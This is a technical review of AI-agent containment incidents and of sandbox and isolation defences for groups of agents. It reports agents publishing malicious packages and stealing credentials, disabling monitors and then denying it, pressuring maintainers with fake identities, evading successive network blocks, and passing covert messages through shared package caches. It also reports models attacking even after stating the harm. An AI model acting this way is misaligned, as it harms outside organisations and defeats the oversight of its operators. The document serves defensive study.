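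In the remaining run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems. Mythos 5 had no prior information about the company. The public registry extended its reach, much as a private package store did for OpenAI's agents.

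In a similar case, Google's Gemini guessed a password at one company and used credentials from a public repository at two others, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Google's head of security engineering said the model stopped in all three instances. Meta said its case involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack. Irregular attributes these cases to a single issue, so they are better read as one fault affecting several customers than as independent containment failures.

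Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that, in OpenAI's incident of 20 September, an agent reached a remote chatbot through the domain name system (DNS), which looks up the addresses of websites, and that OpenAI paused further reinforcement learning runs of its latest internal model. Many sandboxes need DNS, but lookups can bring text in as well as carry data out, which is another reason to follow NVIDIA's advice to restrict them. The agent had no partner agents inside OpenAI, but the chatbot's replies would have put a second model's text into its context.

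Two weeks later, agents interfered with the monitors themselves. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two internal coding jobs in which an agent was able to disable its own monitoring. In the first, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. In the second, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

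### The 122 runs at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models, which AISI conducted to compare results on two simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (8.2%). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

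No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. Willison was most surprised that AISI ran the agents without any network sandboxing. The virtual machines protected AISI's other systems from the agents, but nothing similar protected the public.

The open connection also linked the runs to one another through GitHub, as the shared package store had at OpenAI. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. OpenAI could take its own store offline, but AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left.

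The figure of 8.2% depends heavily on which models AISI tested.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

It also does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. In every run, AISI asked an agent to hack something, without protections that customers normally have. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI cannot yet confirm that the fault made the behaviour worse, according to DHInsights, and some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI also did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering or to leave outside systems alone.

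The 8.2% rate is uncertain even for these conditions because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, and an agent that finds a ready-made account and a half-finished attack has less to do than the agent that started the attack.

### Whether a false belief explains the attacks

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that nothing they could reach was real. Some details fit this explanation poorly. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be unacceptable, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

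Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how far such beliefs drove the attack in AISI's incident, where Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas":

1. They took the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and condensed it into the kind of summary that long-running agents use to save space.
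2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of its tool calls.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

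Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, perhaps because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. The result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers and behaviour clearly conflicted in just three models.

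Correct information about the target was therefore not enough to stop Mythos 5, at least when it was already about to attack. The explicit prohibition worked much better, but it still failed three times in 25, so it cannot replace a network control. All the samples continued from a single incident, so they don't show how often such an attack would begin. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that a model's claim that its targets are simulated can mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning.

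### Forty agents and one website

The October case is the closest parallel to OpenAI's message boards. Trajectory Labs wanted to see how agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would handle an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that do not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* describes how the agents got past one restriction after another:

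1. On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's real website for administrators' credentials and evaluation records. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up and 487 messages to its staff. In some of the messages, they posed as Epoch employees.
2. Trajectory Labs moved the test to a local copy of the site and redirected lookups of the site's name to that copy. On 23 October, some agents realised that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and connected to it directly.
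3. Trajectory Labs blocked the addresses they had used, and an agent switched to another.
4. Trajectory Labs set up a proxy to prevent direct connections. An agent then fetched the site's public pages through an outside service that reads web pages on request.

A separate analysis found that the agents had also used a shared cache of software packages as a message board. One agent posted a way around the restrictions on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, and another used it to obtain credentials and complete the task. This was another case of agents using a package service as an unintended channel, but with a different operator and another company's model. The behavior is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models, although Google may train its models in similar ways, and agents with web access could have read about the earlier boards.

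The protections built into Gemini's API were on, unlike the filters in AISI's runs, and the task did not call for hacking. However, the instruction never to give up was unusually strong pressure.

Trajectory Labs reconstructed the events from the agents' transcripts, while Epoch observed the traffic to its site but did not verify which model was responsible. Press accounts disagree on the number of agents; Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives 80. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, Trajectory Labs admitted that it had not obtained Epoch's permission in advance, and now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to hacking. Trajectory Labs also tried strictly isolated environments, where the agents attacked a fake control that appeared to block the network and disabled it in all three completed runs.

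### METR's collection of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intentions. METR gathered them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests of models' abilities. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and, after a quick review, kept the ones it thought most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, which METR searched using an AI agent. Companies taking part in the assessment supplied the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

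Of the 24 public cases, three come from an OpenAI blog post and 21 from Anthropic's system cards, which are documents it publishes about its models. Those 21 cases make up nearly half of the whole collection. This share reflects how much detail Anthropic publishes and is not evidence that its models misbehave more than others.

METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion is less reassuring for newer models, given OpenAI's October incidents. Neither score measures whether agents worked together.

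In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The OpenAI, AISI and Trajectory Labs cases also arose from very hard or impossible tasks, though testers set such tasks more often than ordinary users do.

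### An attack on open-source projects

Agents have also caused damage outside companies' tests. Eilon Cohen (2026) reports that an account named hackerbot-claw attacked six open-source projects between 20 and 28 February 2026. It targeted AI coding assistants and the automated pipelines that build and test proposed changes. Such a pipeline is a confused deputy if it runs a stranger's code while holding a token with write access. The account ran its own code in three of the projects, stole a token with write access from one, and took over the security scanner Trivy, where it deleted 97 releases.

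Cohen calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous", so a person may have directed some of the attack. Several agents could also have run the single account. The case shows that an attacker can reach other people's agents and pipelines through ordinary contributions, but not that those agents then infected one another. As of the end of September, Green had not seen a self-copying instruction spread outside tests.

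### From cases to rates

A single well-documented case can prove that a path exists. Agents under two operators have now used package services as message boards. An operator that runs a similar service has reason to close that channel, even without knowing how often agents would use it.

To estimate how often a failure happens, an investigator also needs to know how many times it could have happened. Public disclosures usually lack that number, so they cannot support success rates or vendor rankings, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues them. Even when the number is available, it can mislead. Anthropic found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, but AISI deliberately opened the connection in every run, and Anthropic does not say how many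 of its runs had it open.

Voluntary disclosure adds its own bias, because the public hears only of incidents that someone looked for, found and chose to publish. A company that searches its records and publishes the results may therefore look worse than one that does neither. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Irregular told Google about its case in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*, but the public learned of it only in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it.

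Outside investigators can correct some of this. Green cites forensic work that keeps finding more traces of agents on public websites. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to full transcripts, training data and the models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists collusion between copies of a model among the questions METR wants answered. AISI is scanning about 40,000 of its earlier runs, which should give a better estimate of how often its tests went wrong without anyone noticing.

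Incidents involving groups of agents are probably the easiest to miss. In a single transcript, a note in a package cache may look like an agent saving its work. An investigator has to compare that transcript with others to discover that a second agent read the note and acted on it.

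## Experiments with isolation designs and defences

To prevent incidents like these, an operator has to decide where to put isolation boundaries and what may cross them. Researchers have built and tested several designs, though few of the tests involved more than a handful of agents.

### Where to put the boundary

An operator can draw a boundary around each agent, each task, each level of trust, each user or the whole group. Suppose 20 users each have five tasks running, with three agents on each task, and the operator recognises two levels of trust.

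| Boundary around | Sandboxes | What it stops | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 300 | One agent changing another's files or using its credentials | Attacks through messages and shared services |
| Each task | 100 | A compromise in one task spreading to the next | Attacks between agents on the same task |
| Each trust level | 2 | Agents that read untrusted text touching private data | Spread among agents at the same level, even between users |
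| Each user | 20 | One user's agents reaching another user's data | Spread between all of one user's tasks |
| The whole group | 1 | Agents reaching the host or forbidden websites | Any attack inside the group |

Starting a sandbox takes a fraction of a second, so the number of sandboxes is rarely the main source of overhead. Work that crosses a boundary adds more. If each agent has its own sandbox, a coding agent has to pass its files to a testing agent through a permitted route, and the operator has to write a rule for that route. If each task has its own sandbox, those two agents can share a workspace, but every task starts without the packages and notes from earlier tasks. Separating sandboxes by trust level makes it difficult to do work that needs both private data and untrusted text, such as fixing a reported bug.

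Boundaries can also be nested. A hosting company might give each user a virtual machine, each task a container inside it, and the agent that reads web pages a stricter process sandbox inside the container. A shared service can let attacks cross any of these boundaries. Each OpenAI run had its own container, but an attack through the shared package store could reach any run in the group.

### A boundary around each component

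In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) studied assistants, such as ChatGPT, that run third-party apps. An app consists of a description in ordinary language and, usually, functions that the model can call. Assistants often load all apps into one context, where a malicious app can give the model instructions about the others.

In IsolateGPT's threat model, the attacker can persuade a user to install a malicious app, or can plant text that a harmless app will read. IsolateGPT is designed to keep the attack from reaching other apps and their data, but not to protect the first app that the attacker compromises.

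Each app runs in its own process with its own instance of the model and its own memory. Wu and colleagues call this unit a spoke, and a trusted hub connects the spokes. If an email app needs a file from a cloud drive, the exchange works like this:

1. The email spoke tells the hub which function it needs.
2. The hub replies with the format for a request and the format for an answer.
3. The email spoke fills in the request. The hub passes it to the drive's spoke if the user agrees.
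4. The drive's spoke checks the format, fetches the file and returns an answer, which also needs the user's consent.

Ordinary code handles the messages at both ends, so it cannot follow instructions planted in them. The code discards malformed requests and can check a date or a number by itself, but it cannot judge free text, so the user has to review it. To help the user, the hub plans the job from the original query before any app runs and attaches a warning to any request that does not fit the plan.

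Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against GPT-4, using an extended version of the InjecAgent benchmark. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a request for the user's permission, always with a warning. The tests did not involve real users, so the success rate with isolation could be anywhere from zero to 7.6%. NVIDIA has observed that people approve requests out of habit, which suggests the rate would be above zero.

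Stealing an app's data required compromising two apps in turn. Without isolation, attacks succeeded against the first app 39% to 45% of the time, and when they did, they succeeded against the second about 80% of the time. Both apps shared one context, so separate agents might resist better. Even so, treating each compromise as independent, as the earlier calculation for six agents did, may underestimate how far an attack spreads.

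Isolation did not make the answers less accurate, but it did make them slower.

| Type of query | Number of queries | Without isolation | With isolation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Wu and colleagues report an overhead below 30% for about three-quarters of the queries, but 62 of the 103 queries used one app or none. Isolation roughly doubled the average time for queries that used several apps, which are more like the work of a group of agents. The tests also granted every permission automatically, so the measurements exclude any time a person might spend reading requests. On a sample of the queries, running with isolation cost 1.85 times as much as running without it. Some of the overhead should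 be avoidable, because the prototype was unoptimised and started every spoke from scratch.

### A boundary between planning and reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. The planner writes a complete program from the user's request before either model reads any outside material. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program. When the program needs data from a web page, the second model, which is quarantined, reads the page and returns a value, but it cannot change the program.

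Suppose the plan is to open the newest bug report, extract the affected version and record it in a spreadsheet. Text planted in the report can make the quarantined model return the wrong version, but it cannot add a step that emails the project's access token. This property, which security researchers call control-flow integrity, protects the sequence of actions but not the values passed between them, so CaMeL adds rules about which data each tool may receive. FIDES, described earlier, also keeps untrusted text away from the planner, but its planner chooses one action at a time.

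*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. This is hard because such agents normally look at the screen before every action, but the design does not allow the planner to see it at all. The planner therefore writes branches for whatever might appear. The quarantined model describes the screen, a separate check determines whether, for example, a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. These plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five and four for tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

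On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, frontier models kept at most 57% of their performance under the design, while some small open models improved by up to 19%. Foerster and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of several independent attempts succeeds, so a user who makes a single attempt may get worse results.

The design rules out injected actions, but attackers can still exploit the plan's branches. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The plan includes a step to dismiss cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website without taking any action outside the plan. The attacker needs to predict the plan, which is easy for a routine step that appears in almost every browsing task.

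Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's rules about data because a click at a certain position has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to. Their result is therefore a worst case for the design. If a publishing tool has a named destination and a named file, a rule can refer to those. Foerster and colleagues also tried adding two checks, one that compares the screen with the page's underlying code and one that asks a second model, and built an attack on the weak point of each.

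Coding poses a different problem for a plan written in advance. A coding agent cannot know which lines to change until it has read the failing program, and the steps for reproducing a bug may come from a stranger's report. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that designs of this type struggle when untrusted data must determine the sequence of actions. *DRIFT* proposes a defence with rules that change during a task. It names updating rules and isolating an agent's memory as the two main challenges for system-level defences.

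### Enforcing the separation and undoing mistakes

A plan or a message format gives no protection if an agent can open its own network connection. Sandlock, the process sandbox introduced earlier, can give each stage of a job its own limits and have the Linux kernel enforce them. Wang and Zheng present Sandlock as a foundation for designs like CaMeL, which specify who may do what but need something to enforce those permissions.

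Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock's security with ten checks. In one, a stage without access to a private folder tried to read from it, and in another, a program tried to contact a host that was not on its list. Sandlock applied the policy correctly in all ten. The checks show that the rules work when a program simply tries a forbidden action, but they did not test whether the rules would withstand a skilled attack on the kernel. Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs for hostile workloads on shared machines. Dinaburg's tests have made it harder to accept their decision to leave kernel flaws out of the threat model.

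Sandlock can also tighten its rules while a program runs. A coding agent may need the network to install packages but not to run the tests. The harness can withdraw network access when it detects that the test program has started. File changes can go into a separate layer that the operator inspects before accepting or discarding them. In a group of agents, the operator could check the coder's build script before the tester sees it. Inspecting a short exchange of network messages adds only about 35 microseconds.

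Discarding changes is more complicated while a program is still running. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that files and memory have to return to the same moment. If only the files are restored, the program's memory still reflects file contents that no longer exist. Their sandbox runs in a Firecracker microVM and saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In their measurements, an average step changed about 0.005% of the files and 12.2% of the memory.

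| Sandbox | Saving a checkpoint | Returning to it |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 11 ms, while the model is working | 2 ms |

DeltaBox, which Dong and colleagues built for search and training, cut the share of time spent on saving and restoring from 39–51% to 1–2% on coding tasks where an agent explored many alternatives. These figures measure speed, not security, but fast checkpoints would let an operator save the state before every risky step. DeltaBox can also make up to 64 copies of a prepared sandbox in about 0.6 to 5 milliseconds each, which removes most of the start-up time needed to give each agent its own. Any secret or planted instruction in the prepared sandbox would also be in every copy.

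With several agents, restoring one sandbox is often not enough. Suppose an attacker compromises the tester at 10:00 and the tester sends the planner a false report at 10:05. If the operator returns the tester to its 9:55 state, the planner still has the report, so the operator must also restore the planner and every other agent the report has influenced. Restoring the agents does not undo a published release or a sent email. Wang and Zheng suggest holding back a stage's web requests until the operator accepts the stage's work, which Sandlock does not yet do. They also cite research in which attackers exploited rollback. For example, an agent restored to its state before a payment might pay twice.

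### Defences for groups of agents

Defences designed for several agents usually examine the pattern of communication, the messages themselves, or the moment when one agent hands work to another.

According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review of 39 papers, SEAgent records interactions between agents and tools in a graph of information flows. To prevent confused deputy attacks, it combines rules that no agent can waive with rules that depend on attributes, such as an agent's role. With such a graph, a system could refuse a publisher agent's request to post if the request originated from a web page, even if the publisher is normally allowed to post. Jing and colleagues describe a related defence, G-Safeguard, which monitors the graph for unusual patterns of spread.

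The review describes a "dual firewall" for brokering messages between agents. One filter translates each incoming message into a closed, structured protocol so that persuasive text does not reach the recipient. A second filter limits outgoing information to the detail the task requires. For example, a coding agent could report that it had fixed a settings bug without quoting the settings. Across hundreds of simulated attacks, the firewalls substantially reduced leaks and security failures while tasks still succeeded, but the review does not give the size of these reductions.

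Hand-overs add risks because permissions and checks can outlast the work they were meant for. PORTICO, another system in the review, issues temporary permissions and withdraws them as soon as a subtask ends. A check can also go out of date, as it did in Cai and colleagues' shared-file test. On a benchmark of 66 tasks with this gap between checking and acting, combining three defences reduced the rate of such flaws only from 12% to 8%. For a release, a stricter solution is to include a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact files in the tester's approval and have the publishing tool refuse any others.

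Some defences described earlier do come with figures, and the table sets them beside IsolateGPT's.

| Defence | Attacker | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | A malicious app or planted text | 20.2% before, at most 7.6% after | Equally accurate, but about twice as slow with several apps |
| AgentCap, with GPT-5.4 | Planted text | 33.2% before, none after | 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks completed |
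| DynaTrust | An agent that turns hostile after a trigger | All before, 7.6% after | 0.5 percentage points fewer tasks completed |
| Paul and Nandy's four defences | Instructions in messages between agents | 31% before, 1.2% after | 225 ms slower, effect on tasks not reported |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences because the tests used different attackers, models and attacks. DynaTrust's attacker is already inside the group, while AgentCap's has to get in through a document. Operators can use the table to see which kind of attacker each defence was tested against.

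### The reader, coder and publisher redesigned

In the earlier example, a web page got a secret out through a reader, a coder and a publisher, although each agent kept to its permissions. An operator could combine the ideas above in six changes:

1. A proxy outside the sandboxes holds the credentials, and the configuration file contains only a placeholder.
2. The agents exchange typed messages through a broker that consists of ordinary code. The reader may send the coder an issue number, a component, a software version and an error code, all from fixed lists. The coder may send the publisher a list of fixed issues and one of eight types of change.
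3. The agents have no shared service that they can write to. They install packages from a read-only store that the operator has filled in advance.
4. Each agent's network access depends on its purpose. The reader may fetch pages from the issue tracker, the publisher may post to the release page, and the coder has no access.
5. All agents on the job draw on one budget of ten spawned agents, including any that a sub-agent creates.
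6. Only an agent's parent or the operator may stop it.

The original attack now fails because the request to quote the configuration file fits none of the fields and therefore never reaches the coder. Even if the coder quoted the file, the broker would reject the quotation, and the file contains only a placeholder.

The read-only store needs particular care, since OpenAI's agents could leave messages with only permission to install packages. If the store downloads missing packages on request, agents can in effect write to it, because one agent's request changes what another finds there. The operator should therefore fill the store before the agents start.

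Recomputing each agent's reach shows that every path in the original table still exists, although most now carry much less.

| Starting point | Free text can reach | Only fixed choices can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Reader | Coder, private files, publisher, public site |
| Reader | Nothing | Coder, private files, publisher, public site |
| Coder | Private files | Publisher, public site |
| Private files | Coder | Publisher, public site |
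| Publisher | Public site | Nothing |

All 16 paths could previously carry free text. Now only four can, and the other 12 carry only a choice from a list. A compromised reader agent can still make the coder work on the wrong bug, much as a fake cookie banner can steer a computer-use agent down the wrong branch.

Private data can still leak through the coder's choice of what to tell the publisher. If there are 20 open issues, the coder can report any combination of them, which conveys 20 bits per release. The type of change adds three more bits. A misaligned coder that found a 256-bit key could leak it in 12 releases if someone outside knew the encoding. A megabyte of source code would take about 350,000 releases. The broker can narrow this channel by comparing the coder's list with the repository's record of fixes, but the coder still decides which bugs to fix. If the agents share a machine,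 data can also leak through processor timing.

The spawn budget limits the scale of an attack, and the rule about stopping agents keeps a compromised reader from stopping a tester that the coder has spawned. Neither measure removes any path.

The typed messages may also leave the coder with too little information. It cannot fix many bugs without a description of how to reproduce them. If the operator adds a description field to the reader's message, free text can travel along eight paths instead of four, and a web page can again try to corrupt the source code. The page still cannot get private text out, because the message to the publisher has no description field. This protection depends on the publisher posting only release notes, because the coder could hide a secret in the code if the publisher released that too.

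### Combined defences and adaptive attackers

Nobody has tested this combination of changes, and its performance is hard to predict from the literature. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found five papers on isolation and six on access control, but none that compared the two on a shared benchmark. It is therefore unclear whether IsolateGPT stops attacks that SEAgent misses, or whether installing both is redundant. The review proposes testing both kinds of defence on SandboxEscapeBench or RedCode. Those benchmarks cover escapes and risky code, so a test for a group of agents would also need attacks that spread through messages and shared services.

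Combining defences can also interfere more with ordinary work. Agent-Sentry, a monitor that the review describes, stopped 94.3% of successful injections and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. If the reader, coder and publisher each had such a monitor, and false alarms were independent, about 14% of harmless jobs would trigger at least one false alarm.

Most of the tests used attacks that the defence's designers had written in advance. ShellSieve, by contrast, asked a language model to find ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the type of workaround. None of the isolation or access-control papers in the review repeated its tests with these workarounds. Foerster and colleagues assumed a more realistic attacker, who knew the task and the tools and could roughly predict the plan.

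Every enforcement method in the review also depends on the operator writing the right policy. In the redesigned system, one careless free-text field in the coder's message would reopen the original leak even if every component worked as intended. A correct policy also does not prevent an agent from using its permissions for something nobody asked for. For example, a broker would not detect that the coder had rewritten a file unrelated to the bug. In one experiment that the review cites, Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but took them in 17.1% of cases when researchers removed that statement.

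The review may have missed some comparisons, since its search was not exhaustive, and it reports the papers' results without replicating them. A convincing test of the redesigned system would give the attacker the message formats and the broker's rules, allow repeated attempts, and measure how much private data leaked and how many bugs the agents still fixed.

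## Revising boundaries as agents grow in number and autonomy

The redesign of the reader, coder and publisher assumes that no agent can break out of its sandbox, no two agents can write to the same service, and the group stays within its spawning budget. Any of these assumptions can become false, leaving the boundary inadequate, even if nobody changes the sandboxes. For example, a new model may be better at finding flaws, or a colleague may connect a useful service.

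Operators also widen agents' access on purpose. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that by May 2026 Claude routinely had enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which Anthropic would have refused to allow a year earlier. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It believes that safeguards and training have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing. If a failure becomes half as likely but would do five times as much damage, the expected damage rises to 2.5 times what it was.

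### Four stages of growth

The stages in the table are inferred from the experiments and incidents described earlier, not taken from a published standard. Each stage keeps the boundaries of the one before it. The agent counts are rough.

| Stage | Assumption that fails | Boundary to add | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised agent | A person will catch dangerous actions | A sandbox that works without anyone's approval, with credentials kept outside it | Field experience and tests of real products |
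| A few sub-agents | Agents that are harmless separately are harmless together | Narrower permissions for each agent, and limits on what messages may contain | Experiments with two to six agents |
| Hundreds in parallel | Separate sandboxes keep agents apart | A boundary around every shared service | Incidents under several operators |
| Thousands running for days | People can notice and stop a problem in time | Limits on how long runs and their effects last, and one control that stops the whole group | Mainly one incident |

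With one agent, the weak point is the person who approves its actions. NVIDIA found that people approve out of habit. Docker's *17,600 Actions* adds that asking for approval before every action removes much of the benefit of using agents. Docker sells sandboxing software, but its point is consistent with NVIDIA's. The sandbox also has to cover files that programs outside it act on, as Cohen and colleagues showed. Conclusions about the single-agent stage require the least inference.

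When an agent has sub-agents, the operator has to decide what each may do and on whose behalf. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, treats this separately from whether an agent can reach a resource at all. In its example, a gym's agent had limits on which part of a booking system it could call, but not on whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI wants authority to narrow each time it is delegated. Sub-agents of the same agent can still combine their permissions, so the messages between them need limits too. Experiments show that hostile instructions pass between agents in small groups, but most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. We infer that newer models also need these limits and that fixed message formats would provide them with acceptable drawbacks.

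Operators of hundreds of agents usually supply packages and web pages through shared services. Agents run by OpenAI and Trajectory Labs used package services to leave each other messages, and AISI's agents used GitHub in a similar way. Docker advises operators to control who can write to anything that outlasts a run, separate read and write permissions, and compare activity across runs. Smaller groups of agents can also communicate this way. Trajectory Labs had about 40 agents, and two are enough to exchange a message. Contact is more likely in a larger group because only one agent has to leave the first note.

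Thousands of agents can do a lot before anyone decides to stop them. In July, agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours of OpenAI's main message board, or about 6.6 a minute. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a serious concern surfaces, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm in another 30. At that rate, agents would post about 400 messages in the hour. OpenAI also has a central control that can halt output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order, in which time agents would post about four messages. Most of the delay therefore comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do.

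Long runs also leave behind data that later agents can use. In OpenAI's July incident, agents used key material that earlier agents had stored to gain administrator access. Operators can shorten the life of credentials, erase shared storage between runs and cap the effort an agent may spend on one task. The incident gives reason to adopt these limits, but no controlled test at that scale shows which matter most.

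### Five triggers for review

Because the numbers are so rough, an operator should review its boundaries when something observable changes rather than wait for the group to reach a certain size. This is a proposal based on the evidence above.

| Trigger | What the operator can observe | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | A new version, or a higher score on escape tests | Test whether it can leave the existing sandbox |
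| Longer runs | A higher limit on tokens, turns or hours | Test what agents do when they are stuck |
| A new shared service | A new allowlist entry, or one credential in two sandboxes | Recompute every agent's reach |
| New permission to spawn | A change in a tool list or in the maximum depth | Recount the agents and check what they inherit |
| Unplanned contact | Something one agent wrote turns up in another's transcript | Pause the group, then look for the channel |

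OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides a precedent for the first trigger. It requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. After the July incident, OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

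A direct test tells an operator more than a general threshold does, because it uses the actual sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out a procedure for outside organisations that test its models without the usual protections against hacking:

1. The model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses.
2. It then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
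3. If it succeeds, it has instructions to stop and report.

Letting an agent run longer can affect containment as much as switching to a new model. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model built to work for long periods. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a sandbox restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. An operator who raises a time limit may consider only the added cost and overlook the effect on containment.

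Some triggers for a boundary review can occur without any decision by the operator. For example, updating OpenClaw from the audited version to the current one would have changed a flat group of agents into a deep one, so the review should also cover changes to default settings.

Unplanned contact calls for a faster response because it shows that a boundary has already failed. OpenAI mounted no wider response after its first sightings of the message board. Its August plan includes rules for escalating such cases and lists unauthorised coordination between agents or runs as one of the signs. Some alarms will be false because agents often save notes for their own later use. But unauthorised communication at OpenAI often began with such notes, so an operator has good reason to close any place where other agents can read them.

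### OpenAI's changes from August to November

Section IX of OpenAI's technical report is a plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. OpenAI lists its measures under the heading "Changes made", but its descriptions show that it had completed only some of them. High-risk and untrusted code already had to run in virtual machines, and technical controls barred it from direct or "transitive" internet access. The ban on transitive access applies Lampson's rule, because it covers what an agent could reach through another service.

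| Measure | Status in August 2026 | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping agents off the live internet | In force for high-risk work, under way elsewhere | In force for all frontier training by October |
| Attack tests carried out by agents | First tests under way, continuous testing in development | Continuous by November |
| A central control for stopping runs | In development | Working by November |
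| Escalation rules for contact between agents | In development | New checks for such contact by October |

The last row shows progress on detecting contact, which is only part of what OpenAI promised. Work on shared services was also incomplete in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had removed some potentially vulnerable services. The plan a week later described continuing work to isolate, restrict or replace the rest. A significant number of research jobs were still on hold until staff could move them to safer environments.

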